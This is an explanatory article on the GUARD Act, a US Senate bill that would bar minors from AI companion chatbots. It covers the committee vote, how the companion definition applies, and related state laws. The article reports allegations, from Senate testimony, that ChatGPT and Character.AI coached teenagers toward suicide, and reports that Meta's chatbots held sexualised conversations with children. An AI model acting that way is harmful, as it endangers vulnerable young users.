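# The GUARD Act's ban on AI companion chatbots for minors

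## The GUARD Act and its path through Congress

The GUARD Act is a bill in the United States Senate that would bar anyone under 18 from using "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a relationship or an emotional exchange with the user. Its full name is the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act (S. 3062). Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it in October 2025, with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, as lead cosponsor. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the text with a narrower version and approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026. The bill is not law, and the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

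The committee's version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would require any company that offers an AI companion to the public to keep minors off it. The company would have to do this by requiring an account from every user and verifying that the account holder is an adult. On the day the law took effect, it would have to freeze existing companion accounts until their owners passed the check.

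Other duties would apply to every "artificial intelligence chatbot", the bill's broader term for software that holds open-ended conversations. Each chatbot would have to disclose at the start of every conversation that it is an AI system and not a human. It would also have to tell users that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, and it could not present itself as a person or a licensed professional.

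The bill would also create two federal crimes that likewise cover all AI chatbots. The first would apply to a company that makes a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or shows them such material. The second concerns chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. Either offense could bring a fine of up to $250,000.

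### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Companies sell general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for many tasks. People ask these chatbots to explain a maths problem, fix a spreadsheet or draft a letter, and the conversation often ends when the task does. With a companion app, the conversation itself is the product. On Character.AI, the companion service discussed most in the debate over the bill, users talk to characters with names and personalities. A character may play a friend, a romantic partner or someone from a novel, and the user comes back to the same character the next day.

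Companion chatbots and AI assistants both run on a language model, a program that generates a plausible reply to whatever the user has typed. A developer can turn an assistant into a character with a few lines of instructions. Users also blur the distinction between the two, since a lonely teenager can confide in an assistant that was not marketed as a friend.

The bill names no products and defines an AI companion by how a chatbot behaves toward the user. This leaves open whether an assistant that acts like a companion would count as one. Some press coverage has instead made the distinction by brand. Medill News Service, the newsroom of Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the bill distinguishes AI companions from chatbots like ChatGPT.

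### The hearing and the families' allegations

The push for the bill came out of hearings on chatbots and children. In September 2025 the Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Hawley chairs, heard from parents who had lost sons to suicide. eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* reports that the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had coached him into killing himself. Megan Garcia also appeared at the hearing. Character.AI allegedly coached her 14-year-old son into taking his own life.

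Both accounts are allegations. A Senate hearing takes testimony but does not determine what caused a death. That question is for the courts, where families have begun to sue companion companies such as Character.AI. Supporters of the bill often present such allegations as fact. For example, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, refers to children who died or harmed themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots."

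The two cases also involve different products, a companion service (Character.AI) and a general-purpose assistant (ChatGPT). A ban limited to companions therefore addresses Garcia's case more directly than the other family's. The part of the bill that would clearly apply to ChatGPT is the crime of inducing a minor to suicide, which would require a prosecutor to prove that the company knew of the behavior or recklessly disregarded it.

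Hawley traces the bill to a conversation with Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama. *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), from Britt's office, quotes his account that she asked him after a hearing on the subject why Congress could never do anything to protect children. Besides self-harm, the two senators were worried about reports that Meta's chatbots had held "sensual" conversations with children. After those reports, they signed a letter to the company with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and other colleagues.

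Both worries appear in the bill's findings, an opening statement of reasons that imposes no duties. The drafters wrote, without citing any studies, that AI companions can produce sexually explicit content for children, manipulate their emotions, and expose them to grooming, addiction and self-harm.

### From introduction to the Senate calendar

Hawley introduced S. 3062 on 28 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. By the time the committee finished its work on the bill, it had 19 cosponsors, 13 Democrats and six Republicans.

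The Senate Judiciary Committee held a markup of the GUARD Act on Thursday, 30 April 2026. A markup is a meeting at which committee members debate a bill, amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) shows that members adopted one amendment, from Hawley, by unanimous consent. It was a manager's amendment, a set of changes that a bill's sponsor proposes after working them out with colleagues. It was also a substitute, which replaced the bill's entire text. Among other changes, it narrowed the age checks from all AI chatbots to AI companions.

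All 12 Republicans and all 10 Democrats on the committee voted for the amended bill. Six of the 22 voted by proxy, which lets a colleague cast an absent member's vote. By contrast, the committee split 12–10 along party lines on three nominations at the same meeting.

Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, reported the GUARD Act on 11 May 2026, meaning that he formally sent it to the full Senate with the committee's recommendation. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar as No. 406, which makes it eligible for floor debate but does not set a date for one.

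The substitute is still only the committee's proposal, and the Senate would have to adopt it on the floor before passing the bill in that form. The official print of S. 3062 therefore carries both texts, with the introduced text first, struck through, and the committee's text after it in italics. A reader who starts at the top will be reading the version the committee rejected, which is easy to miss in a copy that has lost its formatting. The short titles help tell the two apart, since the introduced text is titled the Act "of 2025" and the committee's text the Act "of 2026".

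News reports have confused the bill's introduced text with its reported text. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported after the vote that the bill would require age verification of everyone who uses an AI chatbot and set criminal fines of up to $100,000. Both statements match the introduced text, but the reported text limits the age checks to AI companions and raises the maximum fine to $250,000. Medill News Service also wrote that all chatbots would have to verify ages.

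Accounts also differ on the date of the vote. Medill News Service (2026) placed it on a Wednesday in its first story and gave the date as 29 April in a later version. The committee's own record lists Thursday, 30 April, and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* also puts the vote on Thursday. Accounts that date the committee's action to 11 May use the date of the report.

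### What senators said at the markup

Hawley called the bill's approach to chatbots "very modest" and told colleagues that the sponsors "could've gone a lot broader", adding that at times he thought they should have. According to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, he also stressed that the bill does not ban chatbots or companions outright and that companies could still offer children age-appropriate products for learning and leisure. That is a fair description for chatbots in general, but companions would be allowed only for adults, because the bill has no exception for companions designed for children.

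Britt argued that companies able to build such powerful systems could also build in safeguards against self-harm, and she asked the leaders of both parties to bring the bill to the floor quickly. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, compared AI with social media, which Congress has struggled to regulate. He said AI is developing faster and leaves lawmakers "even less time to do an effective job".

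Blumenthal warned the committee to expect "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" working behind the scenes, whatever the companies said in public. He predicted that they would appeal to the First Amendment, free enterprise and trust in the industry.

Two senators who supported the bill had reservations. One of them, Alex Padilla, a Democrat from California, raised "potential privacy and security risks" in the age checks and suggested that the sponsors could still fine-tune that part. The risks extend to adults because a company can exclude children only by checking adults too. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that takes no position on legislation, told Medill News Service that such checks typically rely on biometrics or government identification, so verifying a person's age becomes a way of verifying their identity, which undermines anonymous speech. She was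 describing checks on everyone who uses an AI chatbot, as in the introduced text. Under the reported text, her objection still applies to adults who use companions, a smaller group.

Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, defended useful chatbots just after voting for the bill. He cited the Alpha School in his state, which he said had produced "extraordinary results using AI with kids". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill. Its associate policy director, Aden Hizkias, similarly said that children cut off from these tools would grow up without the skills to use them. Both arguments would weigh heavily against a ban on all chatbots for children, which is how Medill described the measure that Cruz wanted to revise. But the reported text would let minors use any chatbot that is not a companion. The worry still applies to products in between, such as a tutoring program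 that speaks as a friendly character and remembers its pupil.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Four days after the markup, PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) noted that the Senate had not scheduled a floor vote. News coverage up to early December shows no vote since then, no attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent and no larger package that contains it. S. 3062 therefore appears to still be on the calendar, where it was in May. The list of actions on Congress.gov is the official record of the bill's status.

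On 25 November, Congress had only three weeks to work through a long list of priorities, led by government funding, according to *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck* (Hagen, 2026). Unanimous consent would be the quickest way to pass the bill in the Senate because it needs no roll call, but a single senator can block it by objecting. Sponsors of stalled bills also try to attach them to must-pass legislation, especially the annual defense policy bill.

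Hawley has taken that second course with a different measure. He and Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wrote a bill to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, and it is now part of a manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill. Mollenkamp (2026) described that effort on 17 November in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* without mentioning the GUARD Act. The article would probably have mentioned the GUARD Act if it were also being considered for the defense bill, but the omission does not prove that it isn't.

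The House would also have to pass the bill. Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced a House version on the day of the Senate markup. Senate support has often not been enough for similar measures. For example, a bill to let people sue over sexual deepfakes passed the Senate in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November. The two chambers also disagree more broadly about children's online safety. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a clash between proposals that a Senate committee advanced in August and a package the House had already passed.

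The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment. If the President signed it on 31 December 2026, companies would have to comply from 29 June 2027.

The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to introduce a new bill and take it through committee again. The earlier 22–0 vote would still be evidence of support but would have no formal effect.

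Democrats take control of both chambers on the same day, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Senate majority at 56 to 44. Durbin is retiring, and the committee chairs will pass from Hawley's party to Blumenthal's. Blumenthal's party supplied most of the bill's cosponsors, so the change of control need not hurt a second attempt. It is harder to guess whether the new leaders would give the bill floor time. Lau and colleagues found that Democrats had not yet decided what form their work on AI would take or whether to create a special committee for it.

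## How the bill decides whether a chatbot is an AI companion

Each provider would have to judge whether its own chatbot is an AI companion under the definitions in the Senate's reported text of the bill. No agency would decide this in advance, but the Attorney General or a court might later disagree with the provider.

A provider could work through the definitions in this order:

1. Is the product an AI chatbot? It must generate responses that are "not fully predetermined". It must also accept open-ended input, in ordinary language or in a mix of forms such as speech and images, and adapt its output to that input or to the context.
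2. Does the exclusion for narrow products apply? The product must meet two conditions to qualify. Its responses must be "limited to contextualized replies", and it must be unable to respond on a range of topics outside "a narrow specified purpose".
3. Does anyone make the chatbot "publicly available to end consumers"? Whoever does so is the covered entity, the person or company that owes the duties.
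4. Does the chatbot behave like a companion? It must act "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". This is the lead-in, which always applies. The chatbot must then also meet either limb (A) or limb (B).

A chatbot meets limb (A) if it either gives "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment" toward the user or takes part in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". To meet limb (B), it must both present at least one "persistent identity, persona, or character" and hold itself out as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity".

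Minors could use a public chatbot that fails only the fourth step, but its provider would still have to make the disclosures and could commit the two new crimes. A product that qualifies for the exclusion at the second step would be exempt from all of these rules.

### Which products count as AI chatbots

Almost any product that runs on a language model passes the first step because the model generates a new reply each time, while a help page that shows one of twenty prewritten answers fails it.

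The exclusion is harder to apply. An airline's booking assistant that can discuss only flights, bags and refunds should qualify. If it will also suggest a recipe or talk about last night's match, it probably does not, even though the airline offers it only for bookings. The bill does not define "contextualized replies". The phrase probably means replies confined to the task, in which case it adds little to the second condition.

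That second condition depends on what the product can do, and language models can discuss nearly anything unless a developer restricts them. Developers usually do so with instructions or filters, which determined users can sometimes get around. If customers regularly got an airline's assistant to discuss heartbreak, the airline would struggle to call it "unable" to do so, though it could argue that a few slips do not amount to "a range of topics". The bill does not specify how reliable the restriction must be.

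The exclusion could also exempt some products that seem close to what the bill targets. For example, a sleep-coaching app might be able to discuss only bedtime routines but tell a child every night that it has missed her. Its messages would suggest attachment, as limb (A) describes. But if its replies count as contextualized, the app is not an AI chatbot under the bill, so it cannot be an AI companion.

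The third step separates the company that offers a chatbot to the public from the company that supplies the underlying model. If a developer sells model access only to other businesses, and a small company turns that model into a public app, only the small company makes a chatbot available to end consumers. Eichen, an attorney writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says state chatbot laws assign responsibility in much the same way, requiring the organization that makes the bot available to users to comply, whichever model it uses.

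An employer's internal chatbot would not satisfy the third step. A program that a school district licenses for its pupils is harder to classify, because the pupils are its end users but the public cannot sign up. The bill defines neither "publicly available" nor "end consumers".

### Whether one emotional conversation is enough

In the lead-in, "sustained" clearly describes "interpersonal relationship", but it is unclear whether it also describes "emotional interaction". A single sympathetic exchange might make a chatbot a companion, but only if "sustained" does not apply to "emotional interaction".

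Courts often read an adjective at the start of a list as applying to the later items too. The Fourth Amendment's ban on "unreasonable searches and seizures", for example, forbids only unreasonable seizures. The definition's lead-in similarly puts a single "a sustained" before two nouns. A drafter who wanted to cover brief emotional exchanges could have written "or an emotional interaction". The rest of the definition also points to lasting behavior, since both limbs use the word "persistent".

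There are good arguments on the other side. "Emotional interaction" has its own adjective, so the two items are less alike than searches and seizures. A sustained emotional interaction is also close to being a relationship, which would leave the second phrase with little to add, and courts prefer readings in which every phrase adds meaning.

The reading that requires sustained interaction seems somewhat better, but a cautious provider would not rely on it. Even on that reading, "sustained" could mean a series of conversations over several weeks or a single long one. If it means a series, a chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions would be much less likely to count as an AI companion than one that remembers them.

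### When the user does the confiding

The second route through limb (A) is the most likely to cover a product that wasn't built as a companion. The disclosures come "from the user", so the provider only partly controls them. People mention breakups, bereavements and exam nerves while asking a chatbot for help with something else.

A user's emotional disclosure should not be enough by itself, because the lead-in requires the chatbot to simulate something. Suppose a girl tells a spreadsheet assistant that she has been crying all day. If the assistant replies that it can help only with spreadsheets and gives her a crisis line number, it has hardly simulated an emotional interaction. If it says it is sorry, asks what happened and keeps the conversation on her feelings, it probably has.

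Many assistants would do something in between, such as offering a sentence of sympathy and some advice before returning to the spreadsheet. The bill is unclear about this case. The phrase "emotional interaction" in the lead-in means nearly the same thing as "interactions involving emotional disclosures" in limb (A), so a chatbot that responds warmly to a disclosure may satisfy both. The word "sustained", if it applies, is the main protection for an ordinary assistant.

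The wording of limb (A) also raises smaller doubts. The plural "interactions" suggests that more than one is required, but federal law's general rules for reading statutes treat a plural as including the singular unless the context indicates otherwise. The drafters also did not say what makes a disclosure emotional, so it is unclear whether the term covers "I hate fractions," which expresses a feeling, or "my parents are splitting up," which states a fact that usually comes with one.

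The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the bill, points out that companies have long designed customer service to recognize frustration and respond with empathy. It argues that a chatbot's attempts to do the same could make it an AI companion under the bill. This objection is stronger for a bot that will discuss anything than for one that can only process refunds, which the exclusion should remove at the second step. Even for the first kind of bot, an angry customer's ten-minute complaint would count only if "emotional interaction" does not have to be sustained.

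The other way to meet limb (A), persistent signs of affection, is easier to apply. A chatbot that keeps telling a user that it missed her or that she is special to it would qualify. One that writes "great work" after every correct answer probably would not, because it is praising the work rather than expressing attachment to the user. A single affectionate message would not meet this test, because the signs of affection must be persistent.

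### Characters that admit to being AI

A provider might argue that part (B) cannot apply once its chatbot has disclosed, as required, that it is an AI, because a character then no longer "holds itself out" as anything but software.

The argument that disclosure defeats limb (B) is weak. All chatbots, including AI companions, must make the disclosure, so on this reading no chatbot that complied with the law could meet limb (B). Courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect. The disclosure is also consistent with most of limb (B). A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still play a fictional character, such as a detective from a novel. It can even claim to have feelings, since it is required to deny only that it is human.

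A plain assistant that has a name and a consistent tone but describes itself as software is harder to classify. It has a persistent identity but does not claim to be sentient or fictional, so limb (B) would cover it only as a "social entity". The bill does not define that term, and it has no settled legal meaning. In a narrow sense, it means something that presents itself as a friend, partner or member of a group. The widest sense covers anything that takes turns in a conversation and answers to a name, which would include most assistants. The narrow sense fits better beside "sentient being" and "fictional character".

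It is also unclear whose statements count. The bill refers to a chatbot that "holds itself out", which suggests the chatbot's own output, whereas the company writes the app-store page that describes it as "a friend who is always awake". The bill does not address marketing, but a court might well treat that page as evidence of how the product presents itself.

A character also has to satisfy the lead-in by simulating a sustained relationship. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up a persistent AI storyteller for a young child. A talking bear with the same name every night meets both requirements of limb (B). If it also asks about the child's day and remembers the answer, it looks like a companion, while a bear that only narrates is close to an audiobook. The parent's approval makes no difference to the definition. The company that offers the storytelling app to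 the public would owe the duties.

### A whole service, a mode or one character

Many services offer several characters or ways of talking, only some of which may act like companions. The definition seems to treat the whole service as one unit, because an AI companion is a kind of AI chatbot, and an AI chatbot is "any interactive computer service or software application" that meets the first two steps. Limb (B) refers to a chatbot with "at least one" persistent persona, which implies that a service with a thousand characters could qualify because of one of them.

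On this reading, adding a single flirtatious character to a general-purpose assistant would make the whole assistant an AI companion. The company would have to keep minors out of the entire service, including unrelated features such as algebra help.

A provider could argue instead that a separate mode is its own "software application", so only that mode needs an age check. The ban applies to "any AI companion" that a company makes available, which is consistent with a company offering companions alongside other chatbots. The argument is strongest if the companion is a separate app with its own accounts, and weakest if the user just changes a setting and continues in the same chat window.

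The timing of the age check also makes the definition hard to apply. The definition describes how a chatbot treats "the user", so the same assistant might act as a companion to one teenager and only do calculations for another. But the age check comes before the first conversation, so the provider would have to predict how its chatbot will behave across all its users. The bill does not specify what share of conversations makes the service a companion. A provider that discovers in March that some pupils have been confiding in its product since January may have been running a companion without age checks for two months.

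### No test of purpose and no named exemptions

The verbs in the reported definition ("exhibits", "engages", "presents", "holds itself out") all describe conduct. The definition does not depend on what the provider designed or intended the product to do, or on what most people use it for. The introduced text did include a design test.

A company therefore could not escape the ban by selling a romantic chatbot as a wellness tool or by forbidding romance in its terms of service. It also could not exempt an assistant by showing that nearly all of its conversations are about work. This makes the ban harder to evade, but also more likely to cover some chatbots by accident.

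The bill also does not exempt education, customer service, video games, voice assistants or health care by name. Such products stay outside the ban only if they qualify as narrow or do not behave like companions. A mental-health chatbot that discusses a teenager's feelings week after week would probably meet part (A) of the definition, even if clinicians designed it.

The Attorney General could settle some of these doubts by regulation. The bill would allow rules needed to carry out the ban, as long as they impose no requirement that the Act does not expressly authorize. The Attorney General therefore could not broaden the definition but might still be able to clarify it, for example by stating that a single sympathetic reply is not a sustained interaction. Courts would not have to accept that clarification, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what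 an unclear statute means. Opponents could also challenge the unclear wording as unconstitutional.

### A homework tutor, step by step

Suppose a company sells a homework tutor as a phone app. The tutor runs on a language model, has no name or character, and remembers what each pupil has told it. A 15-year-old who uses it for algebra tells it she can't concentrate because her parents are getting divorced.

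The tutor is an AI chatbot. It composes its own replies, accepts whatever the girl types and adapts to it.

Whether a tutoring chatbot qualifies for the exclusion depends on how tightly the company has restricted it. An algebra tutor that can only steer a student back to the equations has a good claim to a narrow purpose. A tutor for every school subject has a weaker one, because homework ranges from photosynthesis to *Romeo and Juliet*. If the tutor answers a student with advice about divorce, that is evidence that it can go beyond schoolwork. This example assumes that it does.

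Anyone can download the app, so the company makes it publicly available to end consumers. If the company sold the tutor only to school districts, it could argue that the tutor isn't publicly available to them.

Whether the tutor meets the companion definition then depends on its reply. Suppose it says it is sorry to hear this, suggests that the girl talk to a school counselor and offers a shorter exercise. It has briefly engaged with an emotional disclosure. The tutor is probably not a companion if "emotional interaction" must be sustained, but it might be if one exchange is enough.

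Suppose the tutor brings up the divorce the next afternoon by asking how things are at home. She tells it, and they keep having these conversations for weeks. The exchange is now sustained on any reading, and the tutor is simulating one side of it. The tutor meets the lead-in and limb (A), so it is an AI companion even though the company intended it only to teach algebra. If it also keeps telling her that it cares about her and will always be there, it meets limb (A) by the other route too.

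A tutoring chatbot's memory counts toward making it an AI companion when it remembers what a student has confided and brings it up again. If it remembers only that she struggles with factoring, it has no emotional interaction to sustain, so memory alone does not make it a companion.

If the company presents the tutor as Olive, a cheerful owl who greets each pupil by name, the tutor meets limb (B) even before the girl confides anything, because Olive is a persistent and fictional character. The company could then avoid the ban only under the lead-in, by showing that a chatbot that remembers a child and acts pleased to see her does not simulate a sustained relationship.

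If the tutor counts as a companion and the bill's test applies to the whole app, the company would have to exclude everyone under 18, who make up most of its market. It would have strong reasons to change the product first. It could keep personal matters out of the tutor's memory, or have the tutor refer such conversations to an adult after one kind sentence.

### How California and New York define companions

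Two states have already enacted definitions that a provider would have to read alongside the federal one. California's is in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, which became law in October 2025. New York has two definitions. The first, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), is part of Article 47 of the state's General Business Law and is in force. The second is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which adds an Article 48 on chatbot features unsafe for minors. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

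| Law | What brings a product within the law | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, reported text | Behavior that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, plus limb (A) or limb (B) | None by name; narrow products are not AI chatbots |
| California, SB 243 | Adaptive, human-like responses and the capability to meet "a user's social needs" | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical assistance; game characters that keep to the game; some voice speakers |
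| New York, Article 47 | A design that simulates a sustained human relationship through three listed features | Customer service; products primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance; internal business tools |
| New York, Article 48 | A generative AI system with a natural-language interface and "ongoing, adaptive responses" | Customer-service, efficiency, research and technical tools that cannot respond on other topics; internal business tools |

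California's definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of, so a product could meet it even if it has never acted as anyone's friend. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that, unless an exemption applies, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is a companion. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, lawyers at Crowell & Moring, call the definition broad and warn that the law may turn AI assistants into liabilities.

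Under California law, the homework tutor would probably be a companion chatbot even before the girl mentioned the divorce. It responds like a person, and its memory could help it "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", which the statute lists as one way of meeting social needs. The exemption for productivity and technical help applies to bots "used only for" those purposes.

The consequence would be much milder than under the GUARD Act. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Minors could still use the tutor, so a broad definition does less damage here than in the GUARD Act, which would shut them out.

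California's exemptions also settle cases that the federal bill leaves to interpretation. A video-game character is exempt if it can discuss only the game and cannot discuss topics such as mental health or self-harm. The GUARD Act's exclusion for narrow products would probably cover the same character, but its maker would have to argue that the exclusion applies. California also exempts a stand-alone voice speaker if it does not sustain a relationship with the user or tend to draw emotional responses.

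These are the terms of SB 243 as enacted. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed further bills on 10 September, including limits on chatbot sessions, so a provider should check the current code before relying on the 2025 wording.

New York's Article 47 has the narrowest of the four definitions. It covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalize the exchange, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three, so the homework tutor would not be covered if it never asked about the girl's feelings unprompted, even if she confided in it. Under the federal bill, her confidences alone might make it a companion.

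Article 48 takes almost the opposite approach and covers nearly any generative chatbot that holds a conversation, even if it does not simulate a relationship. The statute uses the term "covered AI companion" for these chatbots, and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes it as a law on companion chatbots. It exempts customer-service and research tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, a condition much like the one in the GUARD Act's exclusion.

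New York can define the product so broadly because it prohibits features, not the chatbot itself. The law bars operators from providing a dozen kinds of unsafe features to minors. One rule bars the chatbot from using personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Another bars unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The homework tutor could keep teaching the girl algebra, but it could not ask about the divorce the next day.

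Some of the items would restrict even a tutoring chatbot that never discussed feelings. A covered chatbot may not state or imply that it has a professional relationship with a minor or acts as an authority figure, which makes it difficult to present the product as a teacher. It also may not flatter the user. New York's attorney general can use regulations to add other features that simulate companionship to the list, a power that the GUARD Act would deny to the federal Attorney General.

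Before the New York bill became law, business groups objected to its scope and the Business Council of New York State objected to its definition, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported the bill.

Other states have moved away from using companionship as the test. Eichen finds that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate conversational AI services that are open to the public and primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not they sustain relationships. The word "primarily" limits those laws to services whose main function is simulating conversation, a limit the GUARD Act lacks.

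### Companies' efforts to win exemptions

A law with a broad definition can still leave out the largest products if it exempts them. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled an Oregon law from earlier that month, but every bill except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots built into another service. That exemption could have benefited companies such as Meta and Google, which build chatbots into their existing products.

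Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and a Google representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing on 18 March. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said lobbyists were supplying full bill texts and amendments. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposes the GUARD Act, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google consistently wanted the same things when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions.

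The shared wording suggests coordination but does not prove who wrote it. By September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) had found that many state bills took shape with heavy input from technology companies. Some of these bills had already become law with language that exempts most of the popular chatbots.

The same bills also narrowed their rules for children less visibly, by limiting when a company counts as knowing a user's age. Hawaii's version required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Arizona's covered only minors who held accounts, which left out anyone using a free chatbot without registering. Safety advocates told Transformer that this was a loophole. Bagchi, by contrast, objected that Hawaii's wording could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users.

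The GUARD Act contains neither kind of exemption. Its definition of an AI companion does not depend on what a company knows about its users, and a provider would have to require everyone who uses a companion to have an account. A companion inside a social network or search engine would count just as a stand-alone app would. The drafters evidently had such products in mind, because the bill's first finding refers to companions on social media platforms.

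## What the manager's amendment changed

The version of S. 3062 that Hawley introduced in October 2025 defined an AI companion as a chatbot that provides "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" the simulation of friendship, companionship, therapy or some other interpersonal or emotional exchange. *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces that text without the official print's strikethrough.

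The first part of the definition excluded very little, because software already had to produce "adaptive or context-responsive output" to count as an AI chatbot, and nearly everything that runs on a language model writes like a person. Most of the definition's limits therefore came from the second part. The word "designed" narrowed that part by focusing on what the developer intended to build, but "facilitate" broadened it, since a product can facilitate something that is not its purpose.

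### Why critics said the old definition covered ChatGPT and search engines

In the first of its two critiques of the introduced text, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that the companion definition would "easily sweep in general-purpose tools like ChatGPT". People were already claiming in court that conversational AI tools manipulate users' emotions to keep them engaged. EFF thought such behavior would be enough to make a tool a companion, even if its developer intended no harm.

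In the week of the committee vote, EFF argued that everyday chatbot replies could count as facilitating interpersonal interaction. Its examples were a homework helper saying "good question" before explaining a problem, a customer-service bot apologizing for a faulty product, and a general-purpose assistant asking a follow-up question. EFF expected companies facing fines of up to $100,000 per violation to block minors rather than let a court decide whether the ban applied to them.

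EFF criticized two rules that differed in scope. The rule requiring accounts and age checks applied to every AI chatbot, companion or not. It probably would have covered Google's search summaries and Perplexity, an AI research tool, because both compose answers to open-ended questions on almost any topic. Their users would then have needed accounts and proof of age, as EFF warned.

The ban on minors applied only to companions, and EFF overstated its case on this point. EFF described a companion as a chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate interpersonal or emotional interaction, but the text required the *simulation* of such interaction. A search summary that lists the causes of the First World War doesn't simulate a personal exchange. A shop's refund bot might not have counted as an AI chatbot, because the introduced text had the same exclusion for narrow products as the reported text.

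ChatGPT was harder to classify under the introduced text. A court could have stressed the word "designed" and treated ChatGPT as a tool for general tasks, or stressed "facilitate" and treated it as a companion because of its conversational manner and the people who confide in it. A provider had little basis for predicting which reading a court would adopt.

### The two texts side by side

The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) is the manager's amendment as the committee adopted it. The reported text differs from it only in punctuation, minor wording and a corrected cross-reference. The table compares the reported text with the introduced text.

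| Provision | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Human-like responses, plus a design that encourages or facilitates simulated interaction | Behavior that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, plus limb (A) or limb (B) |
| Exclusion for narrow products | Contextualized replies only, and unable to discuss a range of other topics | Same |
| Covered entity | Anyone who owns, operates or otherwise makes available an AI chatbot to individuals in the United States | Anyone who makes an AI chatbot publicly available to end consumers |
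| Accounts and age checks | All AI chatbots | AI companions only |
| What the check must establish | The user's age | Whether the user is an adult, with reasonable certainty |
| Outside age-check firms | Allowed | Allowed, except firms with close ties to a "covered nation" |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
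| Notice about professional services | At the start and at reasonably regular intervals | Same |
| Sexual-content crime | Chatbot "poses a risk" of inducing minors to engage in sexual conduct or create sexual images | Chatbot engages minors in such conduct, or describes or shows it to them |
| Violence crime | Chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-injury or violence, whatever the user's age | Chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit these acts |
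| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General | Subpoena power and broad power to make rules | No subpoena power in the bill; limited power to make rules |
| Suits by states | Any violation of the Act | Violations of the account, age-check, disclosure and ban provisions |
| If a court strikes down one part | No provision | The rest stays in force |

The amendment also rewrote the findings to describe the dangers of AI companions rather than those of chatbots in general. It kept the 180-day delay before the law takes effect and the clause that preserves state laws at least as protective as the federal one.

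### Age checks for companions only

The largest change limits the bill's age-verification duties to AI companions. Under the introduced text, a person who wanted ChatGPT to convert ounces to grams would first have needed an account and a completed age check. The company would also have had to freeze every existing chatbot account on the day the law took effect. Under the reported text, the bill would not require a company whose assistant is not a companion to learn anyone's age.

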